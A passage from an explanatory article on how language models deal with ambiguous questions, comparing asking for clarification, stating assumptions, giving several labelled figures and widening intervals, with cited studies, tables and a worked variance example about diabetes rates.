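The last row is the most realistic, because a company checking its chatbot's answers doesn't know what each user meant. In that condition, the judge rated every mislabel wrong but passed 42 of the 52 silent readings. It had to decide whether each answer fitted the question as asked, and a silent reading fits a vague question. The judge might have caught more of them if its instructions had required a stated interpretation, but the team didn't test this.

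The team tried to prevent the errors by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, write down what the user asked for and what each data field measured before it answered. On 53 items with ambiguous records, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9, but the model's questions to the user rose from 1 to 33, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. In 53 cases where clear labels made a question unnecessary, the model still asked one 21 times.

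The team calculates that the check beats both doing nothing and always asking only if a needless question is between about half as bad as a wrong answer and just as bad. If needless questions are less annoying than that, the model may as well always ask.

### When to ask and when to assume

Models seldom ask for clarification unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, all since replaced, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, they nearly always answered, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant documents made them ask even less often.

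In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models ask more questions. They simulated a user who has one reading of an ambiguous question in mind, defined by a short list of preferences. If the model answers for another reading, the user corrects it. The user answers questions about preferences on the list and tells the model to use its best judgement on anything else. Each conversation can last up to ten turns.

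The team counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, with irrelevant ones counting for more late in a conversation. A conversation with none of these faults was *clean*. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on general-knowledge questions, with the faults averaged per conversation:

| Instructions | Correct in the end | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean |
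|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 63.5% | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Always ask | 59.8% | 4.2 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Eight rules for asking | 64.7% | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Always asking prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled conversation length. It worked better on requests for charts, where there are fewer things to ask about, and raised the clean share there from 19.9% to 29.6%.

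The team wrote the eight rules after reviewing 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. A common mistake was assuming the most prominent reading, such as the United States rather than Britain. Under the rules, the model should ask in such cases, follow well-established conventions without asking, and put all its questions in one turn. The rules produced the highest clean share on all three sets of questions, but the 600 conversations came from those same sets.

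Two features of the design make assumptions look worse than they might be in practice. Every reading of a question counts equally, so a default gets no extra credit for suiting most real users. Under the stated rules, every question is also ambiguous, so a model can't make the mistake of asking about one that was already clear. A third feature makes assumptions look better, because the simulated user always notices and corrects a wrong one, while the student who receives "about 16%" has no way of noticing.

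### Which details a model can take as given

*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* divides the gaps in a question about data into three kinds. Some gaps are filled by a near-universal convention, as when a user asks for the highest mountain. Others are choices the user has left to the system. For example, someone who asks about the "relationship" between two variables will probably accept any standard measure of correlation. The rest have neither a convention nor a sensible set of options, as in "What is the average temperature?" with no place given. The paper recommends that the system disclose its choices so that the user can object.

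The diabetes question has more than one kind of gap. Most people would happily let the model choose between two surveys of the same population. The country is harder to classify, because some people would take "adults" to mean adults worldwide, by analogy with the mountain, and others would take it to mean adults where they live.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. A suitable country also depends on circumstances, so leaving it to a default is riskier than leaving the layout of an answer to one.

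Defaults can also change without notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. An unstated default for the country could also change after users have come to rely on it.

### The costs of four responses

A model that notices a material gap can ask, state its assumption, give several figures or widen its interval. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, compare asking, guessing and giving several answers with the formula

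reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words),

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the cost of a question and β the cost of a word. Asking is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. A longer answer is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than β times the number of extra words.

The formula gives no credit for stating an assumption, because "16% of American adults" is as inaccurate as "16%" for someone who meant the world. But the person can see that the labelled figure isn't the one she wanted. To allow for this, suppose that acting on a wrong figure costs another 50 points, and that a label always prevents it. Let a question cost 20 points. An extra word costs 0.7 points on a screen and 5 points when a voice assistant reads it aloud. Stating the class takes three extra words, and giving two labelled figures takes eight. The scores then depend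 on how probable the likeliest reading is:

| Response | Screen, 60% | Screen, 95% | Voice, 60% | Voice, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 40 | 92.5 | 40 | 92.5 |
| Guess and state the class | 57.9 | 92.9 | 45 | 80 |
| Give two labelled figures | 94.4 | 94.4 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The penalties are invented, but the pattern is plausible. On a screen, two labelled figures are best in both cases. A voice assistant should ask when the reading is doubtful and choose one without saying so when it is fairly sure. When there are many readings, a list is no longer best even on a screen, because four extra figures at eight words each would reduce its score to 77.6, below the score for asking.

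Models are not necessarily good at weighing the drawbacks of asking a question. In tests by Berant and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked a question in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 50% when the penalty was 20 points, though it should have asked less often as the penalty rose. After training, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, did better, asking in 55% of conversations with no penalty and in 18% with the 20-point penalty.

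Some evidence seems to count against stating assumptions. Wen and colleagues found that in three of four comparisons, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no awareness of a gap. They suggest that agents mention a gap mainly when it is serious, so the stated assumptions would belong to the harder cases. The scores also measured only how well a report met the original need, not whether it warned the reader.

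### Why one wide interval isn't enough

Widening the interval to cover every reading avoids a clarifying question and adds few words, but the interval then combines uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about what the question means. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can have the information needed to answer and still give several valid responses because the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues note a related problem in predicting errors, where a single uncertainty score can make a model look likely to be wrong when only the person's meaning is unclear.

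Suppose one model puts the American rate at 16% and the world rate at 11%, each with a standard deviation of half a point, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the question is about Americans. The variance of its answer has two parts:

- *Uncertainty about the rates:* 0.5² = 0.25.
- *Uncertainty about the question:* 0.6 × 0.4 × (16 − 11)² = 6.

The total variance is 6.25, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Suppose another model puts all its probability on the question being about Americans, but its estimate of their rate also has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Both models could report the same wide interval. If the user then says "I meant Americans", the first model's standard deviation falls to 0.5 points and the second's doesn't change. The first model's user needed to answer a clarifying question, while the second's needs better data, and neither user can tell which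 from the interval alone.

A model could avoid this by giving separate intervals, such as "15% to 17% of American adults, or 11% to 14% of adults worldwide". The width of the worldwide interval would then reflect the disagreement between the International Diabetes Federation and the World Health Organization, which the user could not fully settle by clarifying the question.

A model can give separate intervals only if it detects more than one reading, and its repeated answers may not vary enough to show that there is one. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks with missing details and collected ten programs for each task. All ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test. An interval based on ten repeated answers to the diabetes question could likewise be far too narrow for anyone who meant the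 question differently.
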